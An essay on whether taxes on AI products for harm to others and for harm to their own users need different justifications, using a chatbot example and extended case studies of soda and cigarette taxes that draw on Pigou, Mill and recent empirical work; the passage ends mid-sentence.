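# Taxing AI for harm to others and for harm to its own users: whether the two need different justifications

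## Two reasons for a tax: harm to others and harm to oneself

Governments tax some activities because they harm other people, and some because they harm the people who choose them. Economists call a charge for harm to others Pigouvian, after the English economist Arthur Pigou. A levy justified by harm to the buyer is a sin tax, and its usual targets are cigarettes and sugary drinks. ("Levy" means any compulsory payment to government, whether it is called a tax, fee, duty or charge.) *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how AI taxation moved in a few years from a mostly theoretical argument about robots to proposals in Congress and the American states.

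One AI product can harm both its users and other people. One subscriber to an app that holds conversations and generates pictures might make fake images of a classmate and pass them round the school. Another might talk to the chatbot until three in the morning most nights and be exhausted the next day. If they used the app equally often, a fixed tax per session would collect the same sum from each, but could one argument justify both payments? The classmate took no part in the transaction and gets nothing from it, whereas the tired user agreed to every session and would be both the person harmed and the person taxed.

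### A cost that falls on someone else

Pigou observed in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920) that people who run businesses attend to their own gain from an investment, which he called its private net product, and not to its social net product, the gain to everyone together. The two differ when A, while supplying B with something B pays for, also does something to C, and C has no practical way of making A pay. In his examples, rabbits from one man's game preserve overrun a neighbour's land, a factory in a residential quarter spoils the sites around it, and smoke in large towns damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on washing clothes and artificial light.

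Pigou's list also includes alcohol. He took from Bernard Shaw the idea that the drink trade should bear the cost of the policemen and prisons it makes necessary. His case for a special tax on alcohol therefore does not depend on any harm that drinking does to drinkers themselves.

Buyer and seller cannot fix this kind of loss by changing their contract, because the person who bears the loss is not a party to it. Pigou therefore looked to the state, which can discourage the activity with a tax or, if the side effect is good, encourage it with a bounty. Later economists named the uncharged cost an *externality*, though Faivre and Cen point out that Pigou did not use the word.

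The ideal tax on harm to others equals the marginal harm, meaning the extra harm from one more unit of use. Suppose each session on an app costs outsiders 5 cents. A user who would get 3 cents of benefit beyond the price will go ahead, leaving everyone taken together 2 cents worse off. A 5-cent tax stops that session but not one that would give the user 8 cents of benefit, which should go ahead because the benefit exceeds the harm. Such a tax will usually leave a good deal of the activity in place. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify* (2025), a paper on carbon taxes, reports that most economists still favour taxing emissions at the marginal damage to others. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, took a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours as the standard example. He observed that economists had largely followed Pigou on it, and then disputed their conclusion.

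None of this depends on the user making a mistake. The student who fakes the pictures may know exactly what the pictures will do to the classmate, and better information would change nothing. It is a separate question whether a charge per image is a sensible response to deliberate cruelty, and Faivre and Cen themselves suspect that harms to rights, such as loss of privacy, are poorly suited to taxation.

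### A cost that people leave out of their own reckoning

On the traditional view, there is no case for taxing the chatbot user who loses sleep. *Sin Goods Taxation* (Antonelli, Castaldo and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reasoning. Mainstream economics measures people's welfare by their own choices, so if users are well informed and choose rationally, only harm to others can justify a corrective tax. Under those conditions, a user who stays up talking to a chatbot has judged the conversation worth the lost sleep.

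The argument for a sin tax rests on doubt about that judgement. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) supplied the term *internalities* for harms that people do to themselves and ignore when they choose. In their experiments, volunteers worked for money by choosing between two alternatives. Both were certain to pay, but the rate depended on the volunteer's own recent choices, so a person could lower his later earnings by chasing the better rate of the moment.

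In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) draw a distinction that helps explain how this is possible. "Decision utility" is the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing. "Experienced utility" is how good or bad the outcome feels when it arrives, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". The two don't always match, so we can't tell what is good for people just by watching what they choose. Psychologists have found systematic errors in how people evaluate past episodes, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that these errors can lead someone to prefer a plainly worse option. A user chatting at one in the morning gives the next half-hour of conversation a lot of weight and the following afternoon hardly any, even though they will still have to live through that afternoon.

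Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, stress that an internality is not the same as a harm to oneself, because people may rationally accept a health risk for something they enjoy. Suppose a late session with an AI does 90 cents' worth of damage to the user's next day, and the user allows for only 50 cents of it. The internality is the 40 cents the user overlooks, so a tax meant to correct the mistake should be 40 cents, not 90. A user who allows for all 90 cents and keeps talking has no internality, even though the session still does the damage.

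Allcott and colleagues give two main reasons why people leave such costs out. One is poor information. The direct remedy is to inform people, and a tax can supplement this where the information doesn't get through. The other is weak self-control, usually in the form of *present bias*, which means giving immediate pleasure more weight than one's own longer-term judgement would. Present bias makes it unclear which judgement should count, since the midnight user and the daytime user are the same person. Economists disagree over whether policy should follow the short-run or the long-run preference, though most sin-tax models use the long-run one. The long-run preference can still differ from experienced utility, because people's plans can also be mistaken.

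Antonelli and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that consumers themselves come to regret overusing sin goods, so a tax helps them carry out their own wishes rather than overruling them. This is a better defence than simply claiming that the government knows best, but it depends on the strength of the evidence of regret, and critics of paternalism (interference with people's choices for their own good, without their consent) still reject it.

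### One formula for both harms

Economists often call a tax "corrective" whether it addresses harm to others or harm to oneself. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) do so in *Sin Taxes*, and add that "sin taxes" can also cover both in everyday speech. We can therefore infer little about a tax's justification from its label. The two kinds of tax share these terms because, in a simple setting, they are calculated the same way.

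Imagine that the price of a session just covers the cost of providing it, and that a dollar counts equally in anyone's hands. Write *t* for the tax per session, *e* for the harm each session does to others, and *h* for the harm that a particular user does to himself and ignores. Now raise the tax slightly, so that somebody gives up one session. By that user's own reckoning the session was worth just the price plus the tax; otherwise a slight rise would not have tipped the decision. Giving it up therefore costs *t* in enjoyment, over and above the saving on the price. Against that, the user escapes *h* and other people escape *e*. The net gain is *e* + *h* − *t*. It pays to go on raising the tax until the gain, averaged over all the sessions that people are giving up, falls to zero. Hence:

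best rate = marginal externality + average marginal internality

The average weights each user by the number of sessions they drop when the tax rises slightly. If the harm to others also differs between users, the same weights apply to it. The tax payments cancel out, because the treasury gains what users lose. Allcott and colleagues describe the rule as a slight generalisation of Pigou's. It holds only without redistribution. If society values a poor user's dollar more than a rich user's, it matters that the gain from correcting an internality goes to the user, while the gain from correcting an externality goes to somebody else.

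The average internality should be weighted by how strongly each user responds to price, because a tax corrects nothing in a session that would happen anyway. These weights are easy to overlook and can change the result a lot. If half of an app's users ignore 40 cents of harm per session, half ignore none, and everyone responds equally to price, the average internality is 20 cents. It drops to about 13 cents if the users with the problem respond half as strongly as the rest because they are hooked, and rises to about 27 cents if they respond twice as strongly. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, found that under mild conditions the best sin tax is higher than the average distortion from self-control problems. The weighted formula gives that result whenever the people who ignore the most harm also cut back the most. They also found that voters will usually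 choose a lower rate than the best one.

### Large gains for some, small losses for others

An obvious objection to any sin tax is that it also falls on people who have no trouble controlling themselves. The best-known reply is *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005), which uses potato chips as its example and assumes that eating them harms nobody else.

In their model, a bag of chips gives pleasure worth *v*, has a price *p*, and brings a later health cost *c*. A person should buy it when *v* exceeds *c* + *p*. In the shop, however, a person with present bias multiplies the costs by a factor β (beta) smaller than one, and buys when *v* exceeds β(*c* + *p*). If the price is $1, the health cost is $2 and β is 0.9, the bag is worth buying only if it gives more than $3 of pleasure, but this person buys at anything above $2.70. The day before, the same person would have advised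 against buying a bag that gives between $2.70 and $3 of pleasure. A tax of about 33 cents cancels the bias. But if everyone has to pay it, the tax also deters self-controlled customers for whom the bag is worth, say, $3.20.

No single rate can suit both groups, so O'Donoghue and Rabin looked at what a small tax does to each. The self-controlled customers who stop buying barely wanted the chips, and none of them loses more than the amount of the tax. The present-biased customers who stop were making the worst mistakes, at the $2.70 end, and each is nearly 30 cents better off for every bag not bought. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order because the loss shrinks much faster than the gain as the tax approaches zero. In the model, some positive tax is therefore better than none if at least some people have present bias and everyone's welfare counts equally. The best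 tax need not be tiny; if half the population has a β of 0.9 and the other half has no bias, it is about 15 per cent of the price on these figures.

The same logic carries over to chatbot sessions, with invented numbers. For every dollar of tax per session, each user drops ten sessions a month, so a tax of *t* dollars removes 10 × *t* of them. Half the users ignore 40 cents of self-harm per session and half ignore none. Each dropped session spares the user the ignored harm. It also costs some enjoyment, from almost nothing for the first session dropped up to *t* for the last, or *t*/2 on average. If the government returns to each user what that user paid, in a lump sum that does not depend on use, then the user's monthly gain is

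10 × (ignored harm × *t* − *t*²/2)

At a 20-cent tax, a user who ignores 40 cents of harm to themselves gains 10 × (0.08 − 0.02), or 60 cents, while a user who ignores none loses 20 cents. Other rates give the following results.

| Tax per session | User who ignores 40 cents of harm | User who ignores none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | gains 3.95 cents | loses 0.05 cents | gains 1.95 cents |
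| 10 cents | gains 35 cents | loses 5 cents | gains 15 cents |
| 20 cents | gains 60 cents | loses 20 cents | gains 20 cents |
| 40 cents | gains 80 cents | loses 80 cents | nothing |

The average is highest at 20 cents, the rate the joint formula gives. At 1 cent, the gain is nearly eighty times the loss. At 40 cents, which would be ideal for the users with a problem, everyone else's losses cancel the whole benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin's argument is therefore strong for modest sin taxes but much weaker for heavy ones.

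The tax can even leave nobody worse off. Suppose the government refunds the revenue in equal shares, and the two sorts of user would like the app equally well if they weighed everything properly. Ignoring 40 cents of harm works like a 40-cent discount, so the users who ignore it take four more sessions a month than the others. At a 20-cent tax they pay 80 cents more. Equal refunds then shift 40 cents from each of them to each self-controlled user, and both sorts end up 20 cents better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this a quasi-Pareto improvement, meaning that each group gains on average. It is not guaranteed, because if only a small part of the population has a self-control problem, its members may transfer more to other users than they gain from better habits.

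The paper notes that a government might waste the revenue instead of returning it. Its model also leaves out habit formation, and the paper allows that even a subsidy could conceivably be the better policy where a product is so addictive that the people who overuse it hardly respond to price. This caveat matters more for chatbots than for chips, because people can grow attached to a chatbot.

They also worried about misdiagnosing why people overconsume, particularly with their more inventive proposal, the sin licence. The tax is high, but anyone can buy an exemption in advance for a small fee. People with present bias can still make sensible choices ahead of time, so in the simplest case only those who on reflection want to consume will buy the licence. Everyone else uses the high tax as a commitment device. The scheme fails if people overconsume because they underestimate the harm, since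 they will make the same mistake when deciding whether to buy the licence. A plain tax is safer when the cause of overconsumption is uncertain.

The licence also shows a difference between harm to oneself and harm to others that the joint formula does not. The chatbot user might decline a cheap exemption and be glad of the restraint. The student with the fake images would buy one at once, and the classmate would be no better off.

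### Four questions for any particular levy

A rate that adds the two harms together leaves open which of them justifies a given levy. Four questions help to sort that out.

Which reason applies depends on who bears the harm. For AI products, harm to others means harm to a bystander, someone who is neither the system's user nor its provider. Many cases will be mixed, since the tired user may also burden colleagues and the student may come to regret the pictures. The question is therefore often how much of the harm falls on the user and how much on others.

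A fully informed, self-controlled user would still owe a Pigouvian charge in full, because the damage to others is the same whatever the user knows or intends. The reason for a sin tax does not apply to that user. In the potato-chip model, the right tax on a person without present bias is zero, and such people pay only because the government cannot tell them apart from the rest.

The harmed person's consent can remove the reason for a tax on harm to others. Pigou noted that the damage done by the rabbits needs no separate charge when the two neighbours are landlord and tenant, because they can adjust the rent to account for it. Similarly, if the classmate had freely agreed to the pictures, the case for a charge on the classmate's behalf would largely disappear. The chatbot user did agree, night after night, but supporters of sin taxes do not regard that as decisive. They ought to be persuaded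 by consent given in a calm moment, as it might be when someone applies for a licence.

The two taxes differ in whether someone other than the taxpayer is owed compensation. Taxes are "unrequited" payments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition that Faivre and Cen use, and revenue does not reach the people harmed unless a statute directs it to them. A Pigouvian charge can deter just as well if the treasury keeps the proceeds, but the classmate still has a claim to compensation, which the charge does not meet. Under a sin tax, the person harmed is the one who pays, and whether that person is better off depends heavily on getting the money back. A user who still takes thirty sessions a month at a 20-cent tax pays $6 in tax for a benefit worth 60 cents.

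## Sugary drinks: a tax rate calculated from both harms

The 40 cents of overlooked harm in the chatbot example was invented, but anyone setting a real sin tax has to measure that harm. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) tried to measure it for sugary drinks in the United States in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*. They counted soft drinks, sports and energy drinks, fruit drinks and ready-made sweetened tea and coffee, but not diet drinks or pure juice. They estimated the best federal tax at 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce, or 28 to 59 per cent of the average shop price. The tax on a 12-ounce can would be 12 to 25 cents.

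### What people buy and what they know

The purchase records come from Homescan, a panel run by the market-research company Nielsen, in which about 60,000 American households scan the groceries they bring home. In October 2017 Nielsen sent these households a survey that Allcott and colleagues designed, and 20,640 people completed it.

The survey included 28 questions on nutrition, such as which of several yogurts contains the least sugar. The average respondent got 70 per cent right, while the 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the sample averaged 92 per cent. As a measure of self-control, respondents reported how far they agreed that they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should", on a four-step scale from "definitely" (scored 0) to "not at all" (scored 1). They also reported how much they enjoyed the taste of various drinks, leaving health aside, and how much staying healthy mattered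 to them.

Purchases of sugary drinks varied widely with both measures. Households in the bottom tenth for nutrition knowledge bought more than twice as much as those in the top tenth. Purchases also differed more than twofold between people who answered "definitely" and those who answered "not at all".

### From a gap in drinking to a price

These raw gaps have several causes, since people who know less about nutrition also tend to be poorer and to like soda more. Allcott and colleagues therefore ran a regression that held constant tastes, concern for health, income, education, other household characteristics and county. They used the result to predict what each household would buy if it scored 92 per cent on nutrition, as the professionals did, and answered "not at all" to the self-control question. Bronnenberg and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison for medicines, where doctors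 and pharmacists buy cheap generic drugs more often than other shoppers.

The survey averages are enough for a rough calculation. The typical respondent was 22 points short of the professionals on knowledge and 0.23 short of perfect self-control. In the regression, each gap is associated with a difference of about 0.19 in the natural logarithm of purchases. Together, these differences imply that the typical household would buy a little under a third less if it had neither gap. Allcott and colleagues, who did the calculation household by household, got 31 per cent.

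Turning this quantity into money requires knowing how people respond to prices. Supermarket chains tend to discount the same drink in all their stores at once, and rival chains do so at different times, so a household may find Gatorade cheaper for reasons unrelated to local demand. Allcott and colleagues used such price changes to estimate that a 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 1.4 per cent. If overlooking harm raises purchases as much as a price cut of roughly a quarter would, the overlooked harm is worth about 1 cent per ounce on a drink costing 3.63 cents per ounce. Their average, weighted by how much each household would cut back, is 0.93 cents per ounce. As Lusk (2020) puts it, prices would have to rise by roughly a cent per ounce for people to drink only as much as they would with a nutritionist's knowledge.

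A well-informed household with no regrets adds nothing to this figure, no matter how much soda it buys. The estimate depends on how people record what they drink. Homescan leaves out drinks bought at restaurants and vending machines. When Allcott and colleagues used people's own reports of what they drank, the internality more than doubled, to 2.14 cents, and the top of their range for the tax is based on that higher estimate.

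### Adding the cost to other people

The figure for harm to others comes from outside estimates. Each ounce of soda adds about 1 cent to health care costs, according to simulations of the diseases it causes. Insurance covers about 85 per cent of such costs for people insured through an employer, so other people bear about 0.85 cents per ounce. If a dollar counted equally in anyone's hands, the joint formula would add this to the 0.93 cents of harm to drinkers themselves, giving a tax of 1.78 cents per ounce.

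Allcott and colleagues did not think a dollar should count equally. Households with incomes below $10,000 buy about 101 litres of sugary drinks per adult each year, twice as much as households above $100,000, so a soda tax takes more from the poor. In their main calculation, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income after tax. This changes the sum in two places:

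0.93 × 1.2 + 0.85 − 0.55 = 1.42 cents per ounce

The multiplier of 1.2 raises the rate because the benefit of correcting a mistake goes to the person who was making it, and poorer people benefit more. They overlook more harm per ounce (1.10 cents in the lowest income group, against 0.83 in the highest) and give up more ounces when the price rises. The 0.85 has no multiplier because savings on insurance are spread over everyone, regardless of who did the drinking. The 0.55 is subtracted because so much of the money comes from people who can least spare it.

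| What the calculation includes | Best federal rate, cents per ounce |
|---|---|
| Both harms, a dollar worth the same to everyone | 1.78 |
| Both harms, a dollar worth more to the poor | 1.42 |
| The same, with self-reported drinking | 2.13 |
| Harm to others, and poor nutrition knowledge but not weak self-control | 1.00 |
| Harm to others only | 0.41 |
| Neither harm | −0.36 (a subsidy) |

If only the external harm is counted, the formula gives less than a third of the main rate. This understates the externality's importance, because the deduction for poorer consumers barely shrinks when one harm is left out, and most of it is then subtracted from the remaining harm. The internality alone would support only about 0.65 cents in the same formula. A Pigouvian argument can therefore justify a soda tax, but not the 1-cent rate most common in the American cities that have one. Even a government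 that ignored who pays could justify only 0.85 cents based on the external harm.

These figures also assume the present income tax. If Congress redesigned it to reflect the same concern for the poor, the best soda tax with both harms included would fall to 0.41 cents (the match with the figure in the table is a coincidence). People buy slightly more soda as their own incomes rise, so a soda tax very slightly discourages them from earning more, and the treasury loses more revenue from discouraged work when income tax rates are high.

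### Whether poorer people come out ahead

Opponents call soda taxes regressive because poor households pay more, while supporters reply that those households also suffer more of the disease. Rough arithmetic suggests the outcome depends mostly on where the revenue goes. An adult in the poorest income group buys about 63 ounces a week. Suppose a tax of 1.42 cents an ounce cuts that by a third. The person avoids about 22 cents of overlooked harm by giving up 21 ounces, but loses about 15 cents of enjoyment, for a gain of 7 cents. The tax on the other 42 ounces is 60 cents, so without a refund this person is worse off.

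Allcott and colleagues assume that the tax revenue and the savings in health costs are shared equally among everyone. If the average person also cut back by a third, each share would be worth about 57 cents a week, leaving the poor drinker 4 or 5 cents ahead. In the main estimate in their technical paper, net gains rise modestly with income. They were more optimistic in their overview for general readers, where they described the net benefits as reasonably flat across incomes and possibly highest for the poorest. They also argued there that a promise to spend the money on poorer people, as Philadelphia did with pre-kindergarten classes, should not affect the rate, because a worthwhile programme should be funded even without a soda tax. That is a fair point about the rate, but a poor household could still end up worse off if its city spends the money on something else.

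### Shopping across the city line

People can also avoid a city tax by shopping outside the city. If residents replace half of the soda they stop buying in the city with soda bought elsewhere, each ounce by which city sales fall prevents only half as much harm. The corrective part of the sum then falls from 1.97 cents to 0.98. The deduction for poorer consumers hardly changes, so the best rate drops by more than half, to 0.53 cents. If residents replace only a quarter, the best rate is 0.97 cents. Studies of Berkeley and Philadelphia available to Allcott and colleagues had estimated that residents replaced about half.

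More recent evidence is more favourable to city taxes. Kaplan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases*, compared Boulder, Philadelphia, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle with weighted combinations of similar places without a tax. Prices rose by 33 per cent and purchases fell by 33 per cent, though the margin of error on the fall runs from about 2 to 64 per cent. They found no significant change in sales in neighbouring areas, where the estimate was a fall of 2.4 per cent, with a range from a fall of 12.8 per cent to a rise of 8.1 per cent.

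That does not rule out cross-border shopping, because the neighbouring areas had 1,340 stores in the data and the taxed cities only 496. If the stores were of similar size, leakage of one half would raise sales in the neighbouring areas by only about 6 per cent, which is within the range. The review *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions* also lists a study by Léger and Powell that found cross-border shopping after Oakland's tax. In *Investigation of spillover effects of a sugar-sweetened beverage tax on beverage purchasing*, Neff Warner, Knox and colleagues (2026) write that studies have found some cross-border shopping in most places, but usually not enough to cancel the fall in sales in the taxed city. For Seattle, where earlier studies had found none near the city border, they estimated a 20 per cent fall in sales of a typical taxed drink. They also report early signs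 of less weight gain and tooth decay where such taxes apply. Surveys of how much people say they drink have given less consistent results.

Leakage can also occur between products, if people who give up soda buy other sugary things. Allcott and colleagues found almost no net shift to sweets, alcohol or cigarettes, but some shift to diet drinks. The best federal rate would be 1.16 cents if diet drinks were as harmful as sugary ones, but the evidence does not suggest that they are.

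A tax's benefit also depends on its base, meaning what is taxed. Most American soda taxes are charged per ounce of liquid, although the sugar causes the harm. Allcott and colleagues estimate that taxing grams of sugar instead would bring 43 per cent more health benefit, because it would encourage drinkers to choose less sugary brands and manufacturers to change their recipes.

### Whether the informed group simply likes soda less

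The method depends on an assumption about taste. Allcott and colleagues assume that people who give the same answers about flavour and health, and have the same income, education and so on, would on average want the same amount of soda if they all knew as much as a dietitian and had perfect self-control, whatever they know now. If people who learn about nutrition never cared much for sweet drinks, part of what they measure as a mistake is a difference in taste, and the tax would deprive other people of something they have good reason to enjoy. Allcott and colleagues call this the key weakness of their approach.

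They reply that they asked about taste directly, which most studies of this kind cannot do. They also tested how the estimates change when they leave information out. Dropping age, race, family size and working hours made little difference, and neither did dropping the county. They take this as a sign that unmeasured traits might not matter much either, though they admit that the test is not conclusive. When they left out tastes, concern for health, income and education together, the estimated effects of knowledge and self-control both rose by about 40 per cent. The estimates therefore depend heavily on controlling for these differences between people, and a rating from 0 to 10 is a crude measure of how much someone likes soda. A better measure might well shrink the estimates further.

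Answers to the self-control question partly reflect the drinking they are meant to explain, because people who never drink soda are unlikely to say that they drink too much of it. Allcott and colleagues raise a related concern that some respondents might be choosing sensibly in their circumstances and only wish those circumstances were different. Halving the estimated effect of self-control lowers the tax rate to 1.16 cents, and doubling it raises the rate to 1.93 cents.

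An experiment could avoid some of these problems by teaching people about nutrition and tracking what they buy. Existing trials like this have had limited effects. This may be because ignorance has little to do with soda drinking, or because people forgot the lessons. Allcott and colleagues point out that the trials don't show which explanation is right. Even so, the tax rate is fairly robust. If half of the measured internality were really taste, their formula would still give about 0.9 cents.

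Another doubt is whether people with low self-control respond to the tax as much as others do. The weights in the joint formula depend on how people respond to price, and Allcott and colleagues did not test whether that response varies with self-control. A later paper, *Sin Taxes and Self-Control* (Schmacker and Smed, 2023), tested this in Denmark, which raised its soft-drink tax in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, and taxed saturated fat for about fifteen months from October 2011. A 2019 draft of the paper used data on 1,278 households that had answered a standard questionnaire on self-control. When the taxes went up, people with low self-control reduced their purchases of soft drinks and butter less than people with high self-control did. When the taxes were removed, both groups increased their purchases to a similar extent. In the draft, Schmacker and Smed attribute this to habit, because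 the benefit of giving up a habit comes mainly as later savings, which people with low self-control discount heavily.

The Danish result suggests that 0.93 cents is too high, because the people with the most to gain should get less weight in the average. In *How Well Targeted Are Soda Taxes?*, Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2020) found that, for drinks bought on the go, soda taxes are relatively good at reducing the sugar intake of the young but less good at reaching people whose whole diet is high in sugar. Neither finding removes the case for a tax, because the American calculation still gives a rate of 1 cent, based on poor knowledge and harm to others, when self-control is left out altogether.

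### Whether shared insurance costs are harm to others

The other half of the sum, the harm to others, is also open to question. Smoke from Pigou's factory reaches the neighbours directly. A soda drinker's diabetes costs other people money only because they share an insurance pool with the drinker or pay taxes towards Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health programmes for older and poorer people. Allcott and colleagues concede that the strict terms are "moral hazard" and, where the insurance is public, "fiscal externality", but they call it an externality because someone other than the drinker bears the cost. That seems reasonable, but the size of this externality depends on insurance rules, unlike the harm from smoke. If insurers could charge each customer for the risk that soda adds, drinkers would bear much of the cost themselves.

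People who consume sugary drinks may already pay some of their extra health costs through lower wages. Bhattacharya and Bundorf found that obese workers with insurance from their employers earn less, by enough to cover their extra health costs. Allcott and colleagues respond that employers may not notice diabetes or heart disease as easily as obesity, and that the finding does not apply to people on Medicare or Medicaid.

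Early death is a more awkward complication, because people who die young draw less in pensions. Snowdon's *The Wages of Sin Taxes*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that obese people usually cost less in health care over a lifetime as well, so on average they burden public services less than slim people do. Allcott and colleagues accept that lower pension payments would reduce their estimate of the externality. But an early death is also a grave loss to the drinker, and the part of that loss the drinker overlooked belongs in the internality. If the savings and the costs to others cancelled out, the formula would still give a tax of about 0.65 cents per ounce, justified entirely by the harm drinkers do to themselves.

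## Cigarettes: whether the state may tax people for their own good

For sugary drinks, the estimates of the harm that drinkers overlook and the cost to other people were about equal. Cigarettes do far more harm to the smoker than to others. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, estimated that each pack costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life, while a widely cited estimate puts the cost to other people at 33 cents. If a government may ever tax adults for their own good, it should be able to tax cigarettes for that reason.

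### How much of the tax rests on the smoker's own harm

The $30.45 covers only early death, not coughing or illness. Smokers die 6.1 years earlier than non-smokers on average, and Gruber and Köszegi valued a year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110, based on a value of $6.4 million for a whole life.

A large harm does not by itself justify a large tax. In Becker and Murphy's 1988 theory of "rational addiction", smokers know that today's cigarettes will make them want more tomorrow, and they smoke because they judge that the pleasure outweighs all the harm and expense to themselves. On that theory they have already counted the $30.45, and the right tax equals the cost to other people. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, smokers are still addicted but also have present bias. They give anything beyond the current month only 90 per cent of the weight that their longer-term judgement would give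 it, so they overlook a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack.

The best tax in their model is lower than $3.05 because smokers who know about their weakness already cut down. Smoking now strengthens later cravings, so they smoke less today to make restraint easier later, which leaves less for the tax to correct. How much less depends on how strongly past smoking drives present smoking and how fast that influence fades. The formula gives $1.70 with values that roughly fit how quickly smokers adjusted to past tax rises. Gruber and Köszegi settled on about a dollar as a cautious minimum.

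That dollar would come on top of any charge for harm to others, and estimates of that harm vary a lot. The 33-cent estimate, from the Congressional Research Service, leaves out second-hand smoke (19 to 70 cents a pack) and the long-run cost of low birth weight in smokers' babies (42 to 72 cents).

| Harm to others that the tax covers | Cents per pack | Share of the total tax that rests on the smoker's own harm |
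|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service estimate only | 33 | 75% |
| Plus low estimates for second-hand smoke and birth weight | 94 | 52% |
| Plus high estimates for both | 175 | 36% |

American smokers were then paying an average of 65 cents a pack in state and federal tax. Counting only the 33 cents, an economist could defend the full 65 cents only by appealing to the smoker's own good or the need for revenue. Adding the harm from second-hand smoke and the effects on birth weight could justify a higher tax without either argument. The extent to which a cigarette tax needs a paternalistic justification therefore depends partly on how well economists have measured the harm to bystanders.

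It also depends on the 90 per cent, an assumption that Gruber and Köszegi chose as modest by the standards of psychological experiments. They looked for evidence of present bias in American birth records, which show how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell between a state's decision to raise its cigarette tax and the date the rise took effect. This rules out the idea that smokers never think ahead, but smokers with present bias can think ahead too, and the data were too imprecise to tell them from fully rational ones. Gruber and Köszegi say they did not prove present bias in smoking.

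The tax given by Gruber and Köszegi's formula depends heavily on how much weight smokers are assumed to put on the future. If the other settings behind the $1.70 figure stay the same, the tax is 83 cents at a weight of 95 per cent and $5.67 at 70 per cent. In a later article, Gruber wrote that his work with Köszegi suggested a tax of $5 to $10 per pack.

### Mill's objection, and his exception

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against taxing people for their own good in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may argue and plead with someone who drinks too much, but they may not force him to stop.

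Mill applied the principle to taxes on stimulants, by which he mainly meant alcohol. He wrote that taxing them solely to make them harder to get was "a measure differing only in degree from their entire prohibition", and was justifiable only if prohibition was. In his view, such a tax amounts to a ban for people who cannot afford the higher price and penalizes everyone else for having a particular taste.

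Mill made an exception for taxes that raise money the state needs. Governments in most countries have to raise much of their money by taxing goods, so they cannot avoid penalising the use of something. Mill thought they should choose goods that people can best spare, and above all goods that do harm when people take more than a little. He therefore approved of taxing stimulants up to the rate that brings in the most revenue, provided that the state needs all of it. His *Principles of Political Economy* argues similarly that stimulants are as legitimate a pleasure as any other, but that people are more likely to overuse them, so discouraging their use through a tax does less damage.

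Mill's exception covers most real tobacco taxes, but not a rate so high that revenue falls. It also doesn't easily cover the design that many economists prefer, in which the government returns all the revenue, because a government that can do that does not need the money. Mill could accept the refund only as a cut in some other tax.

Mill's principle allows a charge on harm to others, though perhaps not for every item in the table. In the chapter on the limits of society's authority, *On Liberty* distinguishes a breach of duty to particular people from a vague injury to society at large. Mill thought that no one should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Second-hand smoke clearly hurts particular people. The cost that smokers add to a shared insurance pool is closer to the vague injury that Mill expected society to put up with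 for the sake of freedom.

### Who has a complaint, and who pays

Mill's principle rests on a difference between harming others and harming oneself. A man who breathes his colleague's smoke all day has a complaint against the colleague, who has made him worse off without asking. A smoker who ruins his own lungs may have a complaint against the company that sold him the cigarettes, particularly if it misled him, but he has none against himself that other people could enforce. A charge for exposing others to smoke enforces a limit on what one person may do to another. When the smoker harms only himself, the state needs another reason to intervene.

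The objection is stronger still for smokers who have no trouble with self-control. In the surveys that Gruber and Köszegi used, 23 per cent of American adults smoked, and the average smoker smoked 18.7 cigarettes a day, or about 341 packs a year. An extra dollar per pack would cost that smoker $341 a year. If the government shared the revenue equally among all adults, and nobody smoked any less, each adult would get back about $78. A smoker who had weighed the risks properly would therefore lose $263 a year to correct other people's mistake. A charge of 33 cents per pack would cost the same smoker $113 a year, but the smoker could hardly call that unfair, because the charge matches the cost that smoking imposes on others.

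Equal refunds worked better for the chatbot users in the first section because everyone there used the product. With cigarettes, more than three-quarters of the refunded money goes to people who do not smoke. O'Donoghue and Rabin's argument that a small tax does little harm to self-controlled people is of limited use here because it concerns the purchases people give up, and the smoker in this example gives up none.

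For a smoker who overlooks part of the harm, the amount of tax paid is a poor measure of the loss. Gruber and Köszegi argued in a 2004 paper that the standard method for working out who bears a tax is invalid for such smokers, because the tax also affects their self-control. Suppose a smoker overlooks $3.05 of harm per pack, and the packs given up were worth an average of 50 cents more to the smoker than their old price. With a dollar of tax per pack and no refund, this smoker must give up about 96 of the 341 packs to come out ahead. A smoker who gives up only a few is worse off, even though the tax is meant to help people who overlook the harm.

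### The tax as a commitment device

Mill assumed that a tax for the smoker's own good overrides the smoker's judgement. Defenders of sin taxes, such as Antonelli and colleagues, reply that the tax can help smokers keep to their own decisions, much as locking their cigarettes in a cupboard might.

Good evidence suggests that some smokers want help of this sort. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish aids that make it less unpleasant to go without cigarettes from devices that make smoking itself worse. Anyone trying to quit might want an aid, but people who trust their own future choices have no reason to make smoking worse, because they do not expect to smoke. Yet smokers often make smoking worse for themselves by betting with friends that they will quit, or by announcing it so that failure will be embarrassing. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above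 a daily limit, which amounts to a private tax of $20 a pack.

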